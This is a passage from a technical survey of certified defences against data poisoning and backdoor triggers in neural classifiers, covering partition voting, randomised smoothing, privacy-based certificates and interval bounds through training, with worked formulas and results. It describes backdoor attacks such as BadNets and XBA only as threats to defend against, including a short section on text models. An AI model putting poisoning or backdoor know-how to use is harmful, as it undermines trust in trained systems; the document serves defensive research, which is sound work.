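Zhang and colleagues found in experiments that backdoor attacks broke both DPA and CROWN-IBP. This does not contradict either method's proofs, because DPA covers only the poisoning and CROWN-IBP covers only the trigger.

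### A certificate for every voter

PECAN combines the two kinds of proof. The defender splits the data as in DPA and trains one network on each part, using a method such as CROWN-IBP so that a verifier can certify the networks. For each test image, the verifier checks each network separately and certifies it if its prediction stays the same for every version of the image that the attacker could present.

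Let N₁ now be the number of networks with a certificate for the winning label, N₂ the number with a certificate for the runner-up and N₃ the number without a certificate. A trigger cannot change the vote of a certified network unless the attacker has also poisoned that network's part of the data. An uncertified network might vote for anything once the trigger appears, so the proof counts it for the runner-up. The number of changes that the prediction survives is

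⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The brackets mean rounding down.

In the example with 100 networks, suppose 60 of the winner's 70 votes have certificates and the other 40 networks might all vote for the runner-up. With t = 1, the prediction survives ⌊(60 − 40 − 1)/2⌋ = 9 changes, since the worst count is then 51 to 49. With t = 0, it survives 10. DPA allowed 24 changes on the same votes, so covering the trigger reduces the number of changes allowed by more than half.

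Better test-time certificates would raise the limit. If the 20 networks that voted for the runner-up and the 10 that voted for other labels also had certificates, only 10 networks would lack one, and the limit would rise from 9 to 14. If all 100 networks had certificates, it would return to 24.

Two objections to IBP-style certificates are much weaker for PECAN. The first is that poisoning can remove a network's certificates or produce certificates for wrong predictions, but PECAN's formula already allows for a poisoned network switching its vote to the runner-up. The second is that certified training may make a network more likely to learn a sticker, as it did in the experiments of Weng and colleagues. In PECAN, this can affect only the networks whose part of the training data contains the sticker.

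The trigger still has to lie within the test-time limit, and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would not cover a white sticker. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use the ℓ₀ norm, which counts the features the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes. This covers small patches even if their content and position differ from image to image. PECAN works with any deterministic verifier, so it could probably also use the patch certificates of Chiang and colleagues.

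Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed splitting the pixels, instead of the training examples, among the networks. A sticker in one corner then reaches only the networks that receive pixels from that corner, both in training and at test time. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method cannot handle triggers that vary between images. A sticker whose position changes from image to image would reach many more of the networks.

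### PECAN against real attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a data set for malware detection. One of the attacks they used, XBA, targets malware detectors. The attacker changes the most important features of some harmless programs in the training set, so that the detector learns to treat the new values as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then gives malware the same values. Existing defences without proofs could not stop XBA even when the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data.

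| Attack | Average success rate without PECAN | Average success rate with PECAN |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.24% | 0.67% |
| XBA | 66.37% | 2.19% |

An effect missing from the formula may be part of the reason. If a trigger within the test-time limit has changed a network's prediction, no sound verifier can certify that network for the triggered image, and PECAN makes uncertified networks abstain. Backdoored networks therefore abstain when their trigger appears, however many there are.

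A low attack success rate does not mean that PECAN classified the triggered inputs correctly, because the rate also falls when PECAN abstains or predicts a wrong label other than the attacker's target. The experiments also cover only two attacks, whereas the formula holds for every attack within its limits.

PECAN computes certificates in seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compare it with CBD, the certified detector, which guarantees detection more often than PECAN guarantees a correct prediction. They consider detection the easier task, since a detector only has to decide whether a network contains a backdoor, while PECAN has to train a usable classifier on data that may be poisoned.

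### Adding noise to the training set

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies, gives a similar guarantee. Suppose first that we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to copies of a test image. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up label.

If an attacker moves the image by a distance Δ in the ℓ2 norm, the clouds of noisy copies around the old and new images still overlap, so the probabilities can change only so much. In the worst case, p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Δ/σ), the same bound that CBD uses, and p_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + Δ/σ). The winning label stays ahead if

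Δ < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 1.28σ. The argument does not depend on how the network works, so it applies to a network of any size and, more usefully here, to a whole training procedure.

*RAB* applies it to the training set, treating all the images together as one very long list of pixel values. The defender makes many noisy copies of the training set, trains a network on each and lets the networks vote. If the attacker adds patterns δ₁, …, δ_r to r training images, the distance between the clean and the poisoned training set is

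Δ = √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_r‖²)

With the same pattern on every image, this is the size of the pattern times √r. The limit therefore covers either many images with a faint trigger or a few with a strong one. These are the numbers for σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1:

| Trigger | Size in the ℓ2 norm | Poisoned images covered |
|---|---|---|
| Very faint pattern | 0.1 | 164 |
| One pixel changed from black to white | 1 | 1 |
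| 3 × 3 patch changed from black to white | 3 | 0 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is already severe for pixels that range from 0 to 1. A certificate that covers the one-pixel trigger on 600 images, or 1% of the MNIST training set, would require a standard deviation of about 19, and no network could learn from such images.

The guarantee also does not cover the effect of the wrong labels. Weber and colleagues define the comparison training set by removing the patterns from the poisoned images but keeping the wrong labels, so the proof shows only that the patterns had no effect on the prediction.

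*RAB* also contains an exact method for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the labels of the most similar training examples. With this method, the defender can compute the result of the vote without sampling noise. Neural networks still need many training runs, which Weber and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

### The price of a probabilistic proof

The defender can only estimate p_A and p_B, because the number of trained networks is finite. The certificate uses a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, each with a small probability of being wrong. Precise bounds need many votes. Rose and Oprea train 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, at a confidence level of 0.001.

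Zhang and colleagues see a further problem in using such networks for more than one prediction. The small chance of error applies to a single certificate, so in principle each new input needs a new set of networks, which can mean thousands of training runs for one prediction. A standard statistical correction lets the defender reuse the networks for a fixed number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a total error chance of 0.1%, each certificate may have only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. This makes each certificate somewhat weaker, and the defender has to train again after the last of those inputs.

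A deterministic method such as PECAN counts its networks' votes exactly, so the defender can reuse the networks any number of times.

### Small random samples

*Bagging*, which Jia, Cao and Gong certified in 2021, replaces DPA's fixed parts with random samples. Each network learns from k examples drawn at random from the n in the training set, and the same example can be drawn more than once. If the attacker has altered m examples, the chance that a sample contains at least one of them is

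1 − (1 − m/n)^k

If an attacker has altered 300 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, or 0.5%, about 39.4% of random 100-image samples contain a poisoned image. If the proof assumes that every network trained on those samples votes for the runner-up, p_A can fall from 90% to 50.6% and p_B can rise from 10% to 49.4%, so p_A stays just above p_B and the prediction doesn't change.

This result covers 300 images with any content and labels, far more than the 24 changes in the DPA example. But each network is trained on only 100 images, about ten of each digit, and the result again applies only to a fixed test image. Bagging does not protect against a trigger unless the defender adds another defence at test time.

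*BagFlip*, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published a year before PECAN, adds such a step. It draws random samples as in bagging and then, with a fixed probability, replaces each feature and each label with a random value. It applies the same kind of noise to the test input. The certificate therefore covers an attacker who alters a limited number of training examples and changes a limited number of features in each of them and in the test input.

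BagFlip adds noise to both features and labels, and requires both to have the same number of possible values and the same probability of being replaced. Rose and Oprea note that it therefore cannot certify against wrong labels when the features are black-or-white pixels and there are more than two classes.

The noise also lowers accuracy on data sensitive to it, and computing a certificate takes hours. Zhang and colleagues report that PECAN beats or nearly matches BagFlip on all three of their data sets.

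### From privacy to poisoning

Each of these smoothing methods came with its own proof, which made them hard to combine. Two works from 2026 offer general ways to do so, and the earlier one borrows its tools from *differential privacy*. This is a limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. For two training sets D and D′ that differ by a permitted change, and for any set B of possible outcomes, it requires that

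P(outcome in B, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in B, given D′) + δ

In this formula ε is a privacy limit, not the radius of a ball, and δ is a small allowance, not a trigger. Researchers developed the definition to protect the people whose records are in the data. It also limits poisoning, because a few examples that can hardly affect the result of training are unlikely to plant a backdoor.

A single pair of ε and δ describes a random procedure only roughly. The procedure's *privacy profile* gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. Saxena and colleagues prove that this profile contains the information needed for a smoothing certificate. They can then use existing privacy software to combine the profile of a randomised training method with that of the noise on the test image. This produces one certificate with separate limits for the poisoning and the trigger.

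One of their training methods is DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network with differential privacy. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, limits each example's influence on the weights and adds Gaussian noise to the update. For CIFAR-10, they used noise with a standard deviation three times that limit and included each image in a batch with probability 0.00256.

These settings allow a rough estimate of how many changes a certificate can cover. Saxena and colleagues observe that one step then behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/0.00256, or about 1,172 examples. Ten passes through the data take about 3,906 steps, so R inserted images shift the training result by about R × √3,906/1,172 ≈ 0.053·R standard deviations. If the winning label has 99% probability, it keeps its majority as long as the shift is below 2.33 standard deviations, which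 allows about 43 inserted images.

Covering a trigger as well costs surprisingly little in this calculation. If the trigger is as large as the standard deviation of the noise on the test image, it adds a shift of 1, and two independent Gaussian shifts combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√((0.053·R)² + 1²) < 2.33

This still allows about 39 images. The estimate assumes a very confident vote, so most images would have lower limits.

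The framework also covers DPA with noise on the test image. Here it treats the vote as if the defender picked one of the N networks at random. If R changes reach R of the N networks, the attacker controls a share R/N of the votes, and the trigger can shift the rest only as far as the noise allows. The combined profile is

δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε)

where δ_b is the profile of the test-time noise alone. With 100 networks, suppose the winning label gets 91% of all votes over the noisy copies. If the attacker controls 10 networks that all voted for it, the other 90 gave it 90% of their votes. A trigger half as large as the noise's standard deviation can lower that to 78.3%, so the label keeps at least 0.9 × 78.3% ≈ 70.5% of the total and still wins.

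Saxena and colleagues report better certified results for DP-SGD than an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues. They found that the earlier analysis had failed to account for how the attacker's influence on a step grows with the number of changes, and they derived a corrected version for the comparison. A certificate is unreliable if its proof is wrong, and the proofs for randomised training are long enough for such errors to go unnoticed.

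Their networks started from weights that others had trained on ImageNet, which made it much easier to learn from noisy or scarce data. The certified limits cover only changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data, so a backdoor already present in the starting weights would be outside the threat model.

### Limiting the number and the size of changes

Rose and Oprea published the other framework in October 2026. Its four separate budgets let them take into account that an attacker may alter many images but only slightly. Bagging ignores the size of the changes, and RAB adds it up over the whole training set.

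Their method draws a random sample of k examples, adds noise to each, trains a network on them, and adds noise to the test image. To prove a prediction stable, they bound how much the attack can change the distribution of outcomes, using *f-divergences*, which measure the difference between two probability distributions. One of these, the *hockey-stick divergence*, also defines a privacy profile, so the two frameworks use much the same mathematics.

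With Gaussian noise the calculation is short. Let ε_f be the largest ℓ2 change to a training image, ε_te the largest change to the test image and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If a sample contains s poisoned images, the attack has moved it and the test image by at most

r_s = √(ε_f²·s + ε_te²)/σ

standard deviations, which can change the probability of any label by at most 2Φ(r_s/2) − 1. The number s follows a binomial distribution, since each of the k draws picks a poisoned image with probability m/n. Averaging over s gives a limit τ on the total change:

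τ = Σ_s P(s)·(2Φ(r_s/2) − 1)

The earlier example, with samples of 100 images and 0.5% of the data poisoned, shows what the noise adds. Suppose each poisoned image moves by at most one standard deviation of the noise, and the trigger moves the test image by at most half of one:

| Method and attack | Largest change in a label's probability |
|---|---|
| Bagging alone, poisoned training data | 39.4 points |
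| Bagging with noise, poisoned training data | 16.5 points |
| Bagging with noise, poisoned training data and trigger | 29.9 points |

A prediction with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 survives any change of less than 40 percentage points in each probability. With noise, it therefore also withstands the trigger and has 10 points to spare. RAB's certificate would fail in this case because its networks are trained on all 300 poisoned images, which move the training set by √300 ≈ 17 standard deviations, against a limit of 1.28.

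The experiments show the same contrast. On MNIST-17, which contains only 1s and 7s, Rose and Oprea let the attacker change each poisoned image and the test image by up to 1 in the ℓ2 norm, but kept the labels correct. RAB certified nothing useful once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% when 2% of the data, or roughly 250 images, was poisoned.

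This is a clear advance on RAB, but a certified accuracy of 45% on two classes is still modest. It is no better than the accuracy of a classifier that always outputs "1", which would be right on about half of the test images and perfectly robust to poisoning because its output doesn't depend on the training data.

Limiting the size of the changes also helps only when the limit is small. On the full MNIST data, without a trigger, the certificates covered many more poisoned images than bagging alone when each image could change by at most 1. At a limit of 2, they were nearly the same as for bagging alone, which allows changes of any size. Turning four black pixels white is already a change of 2. For a 3 × 3 white patch, the noise would therefore add little protection on the training side, though it would still be needed to cover the patch at test time.

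Random noise on the labels improved on bagging only when there were two classes, presumably because a single wrong label does much more damage than a few wrong pixels. On MNIST-17, strong noise on both pixels and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training data. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand well when to rely on small samples and when to rely on noise.

### How many poisoned examples attackers use

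In the backdoor attacks described in earlier sections, Gao and colleagues poisoned 250 CIFAR-10 images, Lorenz and colleagues poisoned about 600 MNIST images, and Weng and colleagues poisoned about 3,000 MNIST images.

DPA and PECAN can reach these numbers only with very small parts. Even a unanimous vote among N networks survives at most N/2 changes. The 250 altered CIFAR-10 images count as 500 changes, so the defender would need about 1,000 networks, each trained on 50 images. If the defender could assign images to parts by something the attacker cannot alter, such as a fixed serial number, each altered image would affect only one network. The defender would still need about 500 networks, each trained on 100 images, and all of them would have to agree and, for PECAN, have certificates.

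Bagging does better on MNIST, but it runs into the same limit. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, these are the largest samples for which the simple calculation above still gives a certificate:

| Share of MNIST poisoned | Poisoned images | Largest sample per network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 | 101 images |
| 1% | 600 | 50 images |
| 5% | 3,000 | 9 images |

At 5%, a network would have to learn ten digits from nine images. Tighter proofs allow somewhat larger samples, but a sample small enough to miss the poison is still too small to learn much from.

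The comparison is less discouraging for two reasons. Researchers often choose high poisoning rates to make an attack reliable, and an attacker who has to slip images into someone else's collection may manage only a few dozen. The certified number is also a worst case, in which every poisoned example changes a network's vote. If 250 marked images are spread evenly over 100 parts, each network trains on two or three of them among 500, and many networks may never learn the trigger. PECAN's low attack success rates are consistent with this, but the defender has no proof of robustness above the certified number.

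### Text

Almost all of this evidence comes from small images and fixed lists of software features. Saxena and colleagues cite one smoothing defence designed for language tasks, *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024).

Voting suits a text classifier, such as a spam filter, because its networks choose from a short list of labels and the defender can count how many agree. Voting is harder to apply to a model that writes text, because even two models trained on clean data rarely give the same answer word for word. The defender would have to decide what counts as a vote, such as each model's choice of next word. Splitting the data into 100 parts would also leave each model with 1% of the text, and every answer would require running all 100 models.

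The certificates based on noise require training even more models. DP-SGD avoids splitting the data, but Saxena and colleagues still have to train many networks to estimate the probabilities in the proof, which rules the method out for a model that takes weeks to train. A defender who can train only once needs a proof that tracks the effect of the poisoned examples throughout training. *FullCert* and *Abstract Gradient Training* attempt this with interval bounds.

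## The view that the training data must be certified: interval bounds through training

Interval arithmetic can bound a network's weights during training as well as the activations of a trained network. The defender keeps a lower and an upper bound for every weight and updates these bounds at each training step. If every network within the final bounds gives the same prediction, no permitted poisoning can change it. Plain intervals add little computation to training, but the bounds widen at every step. So far, researchers have obtained useful certificates only for small networks or short training runs, and mostly for very small changes to the data.

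### An interval for every weight

Gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeats the update

θ_new = θ − α·g

where α is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of training examples. The attacker cannot influence the initial weights, so their intervals have zero width. In the first step, only the poisoned examples have uncertain gradients. From then on the weights are uncertain too, which makes the gradient of every clean example uncertain as well.

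The forward pass now has to multiply intervals by intervals. If a layer's weights have centre W and half-widths R, and its inputs have centre μ and half-widths r, then (leaving out the constant b) the output has

centre Wμ and half-widths |W| r + R(|μ| + r)

With fixed weights, R is zero and the formula reduces to ordinary IBP. When the weights vary, the bounds can be looser than necessary even for one multiplication. For example, a weight between 1 and 3 and an input between 2 and 4 give a centre of 6 and a half-width of 6, so the lower bound is 0, although the smallest possible product is 2.

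The backward pass works in the same way. A weight's gradient is its input activation times an error signal passed back from the loss, and both are intervals. The update subtracts the largest possible gradient from the weight's lower bound and the smallest from its upper bound. To test an input, the defender runs it through the network with the final weight intervals. To cover a trigger as well, the defender only needs to use an interval for each pixel of the test input.

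In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues state that such a proof assumes the attacker cannot change the initial weights, the order of the training examples or settings such as the step size. The threat model therefore excludes a dishonest supplier who controls the training.

### One weight, followed by hand

The following model, invented for illustration, has a single weight w and predicts w·x. Its only training example has x = 1, and the attacker can set the label y to anything from 0.9 to 1.1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is w − y. Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1.

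In the first step the gradient lies between −1.1 and −0.9, which moves w to between 0.09 and 0.11. In the second, interval arithmetic puts the gradient between 0.09 − 1.1 = −1.01 and 0.11 − 0.9 = −0.79, so the new bounds are

lower: 0.09 + 0.079 = 0.169

upper: 0.11 + 0.101 = 0.211

The true range is slightly narrower. A label y gives w = 0.1y after one step and 0.19y after two, so w lies between 0.171 and 0.209.

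If the weight interval has width d, the gradient interval has width d + 0.2, and subtracting intervals adds their widths:

interval width: d + 0.1·(d + 0.2) = 1.1d + 0.02

true width: 0.9d + 0.02

The true width tends to 0.2, because the weight settles at whatever label the attacker chose. The interval width grows without limit:

| Steps | Interval bounds on w | True range of w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.169 to 0.211 | 0.171 to 0.209 |
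| 10 | 0.492 to 0.811 | 0.586 to 0.716 |
| 20 | 0.306 to 1.451 | 0.791 to 0.966 |
| 50 | −10.6 to 12.6 | 0.895 to 1.094 |

Suppose the model classifies an input as positive when w·x is above 0.4, and the attacker may also move a test input from 1 to anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. After 10 training steps, the lower bound on the output is 0.492 × 0.9 ≈ 0.443, which is above the threshold, so the prediction is certified against poisoning and test-time changes together. After 20 steps, the bound has dropped to 0.275 and the prediction is no longer certified, even though the true lowest output has risen from 0.528 to 0.712.

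The bounds are loose because w appears twice in the update w − 0.1(w − y), and interval arithmetic combines the highest w in one place with the lowest w in the other. Rewriting the update as 0.9w + 0.1y would remove the repetition and make the bounds exact, but the gradients of a real network depend on all its weights and rarely simplify like this.

In FullCert, Lorenz and colleagues analyse the same problem for convex losses and find that training with intervals starts to diverge as soon as the weight interval contains the optimum. In the example, the optimum is the attacker's label, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The weight interval first reaches that range at step 12, when it runs from 0.504 to 0.931, and its lower end falls from then on.

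They conclude that training should take few, small steps. The example supports taking few steps, but not making them small. A single step of size 1 gives the exact range, 0.9 to 1.1, and a second step triples its width. Smaller steps don't help because training then needs more of them. The width is 1.21 after 40 steps of 0.05, compared with 1.15 after 20 steps of 0.1. Their experiments on a toy problem also favoured fairly large steps. Certified accuracy was 71% with a step size of 0.01 and 75% with a step size of 1, and they attribute the difference to faster convergence.

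### Small changes to every example

FullCert certifies against an attacker who can change every feature of every training example and of the test input by up to ε, but cannot change labels. Lorenz and colleagues describe it as the first deterministic certificate to cover poisoning and test-time changes together.

They tested it on Two-Moons, points in the plane that form two interleaved half circles, and on MNIST 1/7, the pair of digits Rose and Oprea used. Small fully connected networks trained from scratch reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons at ε = 0.001 and 60% on MNIST 1/7 at ε = 0.0001. Guessing would give about 50%. Training first on 100 clean examples raised these figures, but the defender then needs examples that the attacker cannot alter.

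If pixels run from 0 to 1, the MNIST radius of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness step, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The result shows that such a proof is possible, but it does not cover any trigger that an attacker could use.

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius ε grows. For two-layer networks on Two-Moons, it averaged 83.9% at ε = 0.0001, 71.5% at 0.01 and 36.7% at 0.1, the last of which is worse than guessing. Changing the batch size from 50 to 1,000 made almost no difference. This makes sense if the attacker can alter every example, since a larger batch adds no clean data to dilute the poison.

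FullCert trains one network, while voting methods may need to train a thousand. A pass through MNIST 1/7 took 2 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for ordinary training. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not control rounding errors, though they expect the effect to be negligible.

### A limited number of poisoned examples

Most backdoor attackers change only some of the training examples. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits how many examples the attacker may alter. One version of its threat model also limits how far the attacker may move the features and labels. The other allows the attacker to replace up to n examples with anything.

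They handle limited changes by adding up the gradient bounds of all examples in a batch and widening the total by the n largest effects that poisoning could have. If the one-weight model had a batch of 100 identical examples and the attacker could change one label, the gradient interval would have width d + 0.002 instead of d + 0.2. After 50 steps, the weight interval would be 0.23 wide instead of 23.3. The width still grows by a factor of about 1.1 at each step, so limiting the attacker to a few changes delays the divergence but does not prevent it.

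This calculation assumes a stronger attacker than any real one. It picks the n worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose the same examples for all of them. It also lets the attacker poison n examples in every batch. A certificate for n poisoned examples per batch is therefore valid for n in the whole training set, but it is usually pessimistic.

Replacing examples creates a further difficulty because a single arbitrary example could have an enormous gradient. The team solves this by *clipping*, which limits every component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. In a batch of b examples, n replacements can then contribute only between −nκ/b and nκ/b to each component of the average gradient. The certificate covers any content in the training data, including stickers and wrong labels, but only for a network trained with clipping.

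For backdoors, Sosnin and colleagues compute an upper bound on the share of test inputs for which some weights within the intervals and some permitted trigger produce a wrong output. No backdoor attack within the threat model can have a success rate above this bound.

Their most detailed test of this bound used retinal scans, which the network had to classify as normal or abnormal. They first trained a small convolutional network on trusted scans, leaving out the rarest class, which shows deposits called drusen. They then trained only the final dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them drusen scans that an attacker might have poisoned. This second stage raised accuracy on the drusen scans from about 50% to over 80%.

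The guarantee held up fairly well against wrong labels. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the network before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. When the attacker could instead change pixels by 0.02, about 500 scans were enough.

The backdoor result was much weaker. Even with no poisoning, test-time changes of 0.009, or just over two brightness steps, brought certified accuracy below 50%. The test-time part of the proof caused this limit, and the team notes that a tighter verifier could improve the result.

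They also bounded the errors of two networks that predict numbers. One forecasts household electricity use with a single hidden layer of 50 units. Its error bounds remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch. The other, a larger convolutional network, predicts steering angles from road images. Again, only its dense layers could be poisoned, during fine-tuning on a video with difficult lighting.

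The basic interval calculation takes about four times as much arithmetic as an ordinary training step, but Sosnin and colleagues found that it usually added less than twice the normal running time. For label poisoning on MNIST, the interval method produced certificates in seconds, while a partition vote with 3,000 networks took about 20 hours. The vote gave stronger guarantees and higher certified accuracy in every setting they compared.

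### Exact constraints instead of boxes

*Abstract Gradient Training*, from November 2025, also measures how much of the looseness comes from the intervals themselves. The test was small enough to check by brute force. Sosnin's team trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points from two half circles, and the attacker could flip one label. They trained it on every possible flipped data set and compared the results with bounds from mixed-integer programming, which can describe training exactly:

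| Bounding method | Total width of the ten weight intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation of all 14 steps | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact constraints, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact constraints for all 14 steps | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

Every bound from the last method was tight, meaning that some label flip produced a weight equal to the bound. Interval arithmetic gave bounds 22 times as wide but ran almost 1,500 times as fast.

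Applying exact constraints to one step at a time removed less than half of the interval width. This is probably because the method still reduces the weights to a box after each step, which loses information about which weight values can occur together. With ten weights, the box contains many combinations that no poisoned training set can produce. This loss doesn't occur with a single weight, so exact constraints would give the true width in the earlier example.

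*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) bounds the weights one training step at a time, because describing a whole training run exactly would take too much computation. At each step, a solver finds the smallest and largest value that the update could give each weight, so a network with 100 weights needs 200 optimisations. The constraints use the same old weight in the gradient and in the subtraction, so the intervals can shrink as training converges.

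The benefit on Two-Moons appears at the largest radius. These are the average certified accuracies for small two-layer networks:

| ε | FullCert | Method of Sosnin and colleagues | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |

The comparison with FullCert is imperfect because Lorenz and colleagues copied FullCert's figures from the earlier paper, which used 1,000 training points, while MIBP-Cert used 100. They did retrain the method of Sosnin's team in a matching setup, and it shows the same drop at ε = 0.01.

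The MIBP-Cert paper also claims that its method is much more stable than FullCert, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.05 at the smallest radius, compared with 3.60. The two numbers can't be in the same unit, because with 200 test points each accuracy is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, and runs that average 83.3% must have a standard deviation of at least 0.2 points. If 0.05 is a fraction, it means 5 points, which is more than FullCert's 3.60. At ε = 0.01 the same reading gives 6 points for MIBP-Cert and 11.2 for FullCert, so MIBP-Cert would still be more stable where the bounds matter most.

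On a breast cancer data set with 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of the test cases at ε = 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. At ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%.

Mixed-integer constraints can also describe changes that have no natural radius. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had not answered the mental health questions. When each missing answer in the training data was allowed to take any valid value, 98.6% of test predictions provably stayed the same. When they assumed that people might have overstated their mental health by one grade, the figure was 91.5%. The classifier was right only 56.3% of the time, so these certificates mostly concern the stability of its predictions, not their correctness.

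The method is slow even for such small networks. At ε = 0.0001, one pass through the 100 training points took 19 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. Running time rose much faster than the number of weights, from 0.75 seconds per pass with 27 weights to 4.79 seconds with 102 and 27.7 seconds with 152, although the paper describes the two as roughly proportional.

### Very wide networks

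For very wide networks, a proof does not need to follow the training steps. As the layers get wider, gradient descent behaves more and more like kernel regression, in which the similarities between examples do not depend on the labels. With a squared-error loss, the prediction for a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ a_i y_i, plus a fixed term. An attacker who can move n labels by up to ν each can shift the prediction by at most ν times the sum of the n largest |a_i|, and this bound is exact. Poisoned inputs are harder to handle because they also change the similarities. The same approach extends to graph networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, by their features and links. A strict guarantee for a network of finite width would also have to bound its difference from kernel regression. Building the kernel for MNIST requires computing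 the similarities of about 1.8 billion pairs of images.

### What limits the scale

Training length is the most serious constraint. Gowal and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 60,000 steps, whereas the exact calculation in *Abstract Gradient Training* covered 14. The MIBP-Cert networks for Two-Moons typically converged after 5 to 10 passes, each a single update because all 100 training points were in one batch. Plain intervals can cover more steps because each step is quick to compute, but the bounds get increasingly loose as training continues. Starting from a network that has already learned most of the task shortens the run, which is why the retina and steering experiments trained only the last layers. The guarantees from those experiments do not cover a backdoor planted in the earlier training.

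Large batches help when the number of poisoned examples is limited, because each one has less influence on the average gradient. They also require more clean data, and Sosnin and colleagues report that informative bounds often need larger batches and fewer passes over the data than normal training. Their bounds were also looser for wider and deeper networks. Problems with many classes are harder too, because interval bounds on the usual multi-class loss are loose. For the MNIST experiment, they had to compress each image to 32 numbers and train a linear classifier.

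None of these experiments certified a network against a sticker backdoor. The threat model with replaced examples covers stickers in the training data, and the set of permitted test inputs could in principle include every image with a small patch. But the retina experiment allowed only faint changes at test time, and its certificates were weak even against those.

Sosnin's team suggests combining interval bounds with partition voting. If interval bounds could show that every network's vote withstands any single change to its part of the data, an attacker would need at least two changes, not one, to flip each vote. A majority that survives the loss of 24 votes would then survive 49 changes instead of 24. But each voting network trains on only a few hundred examples, and Sosnin and colleagues found interval bounds extremely loose when data was scarce.
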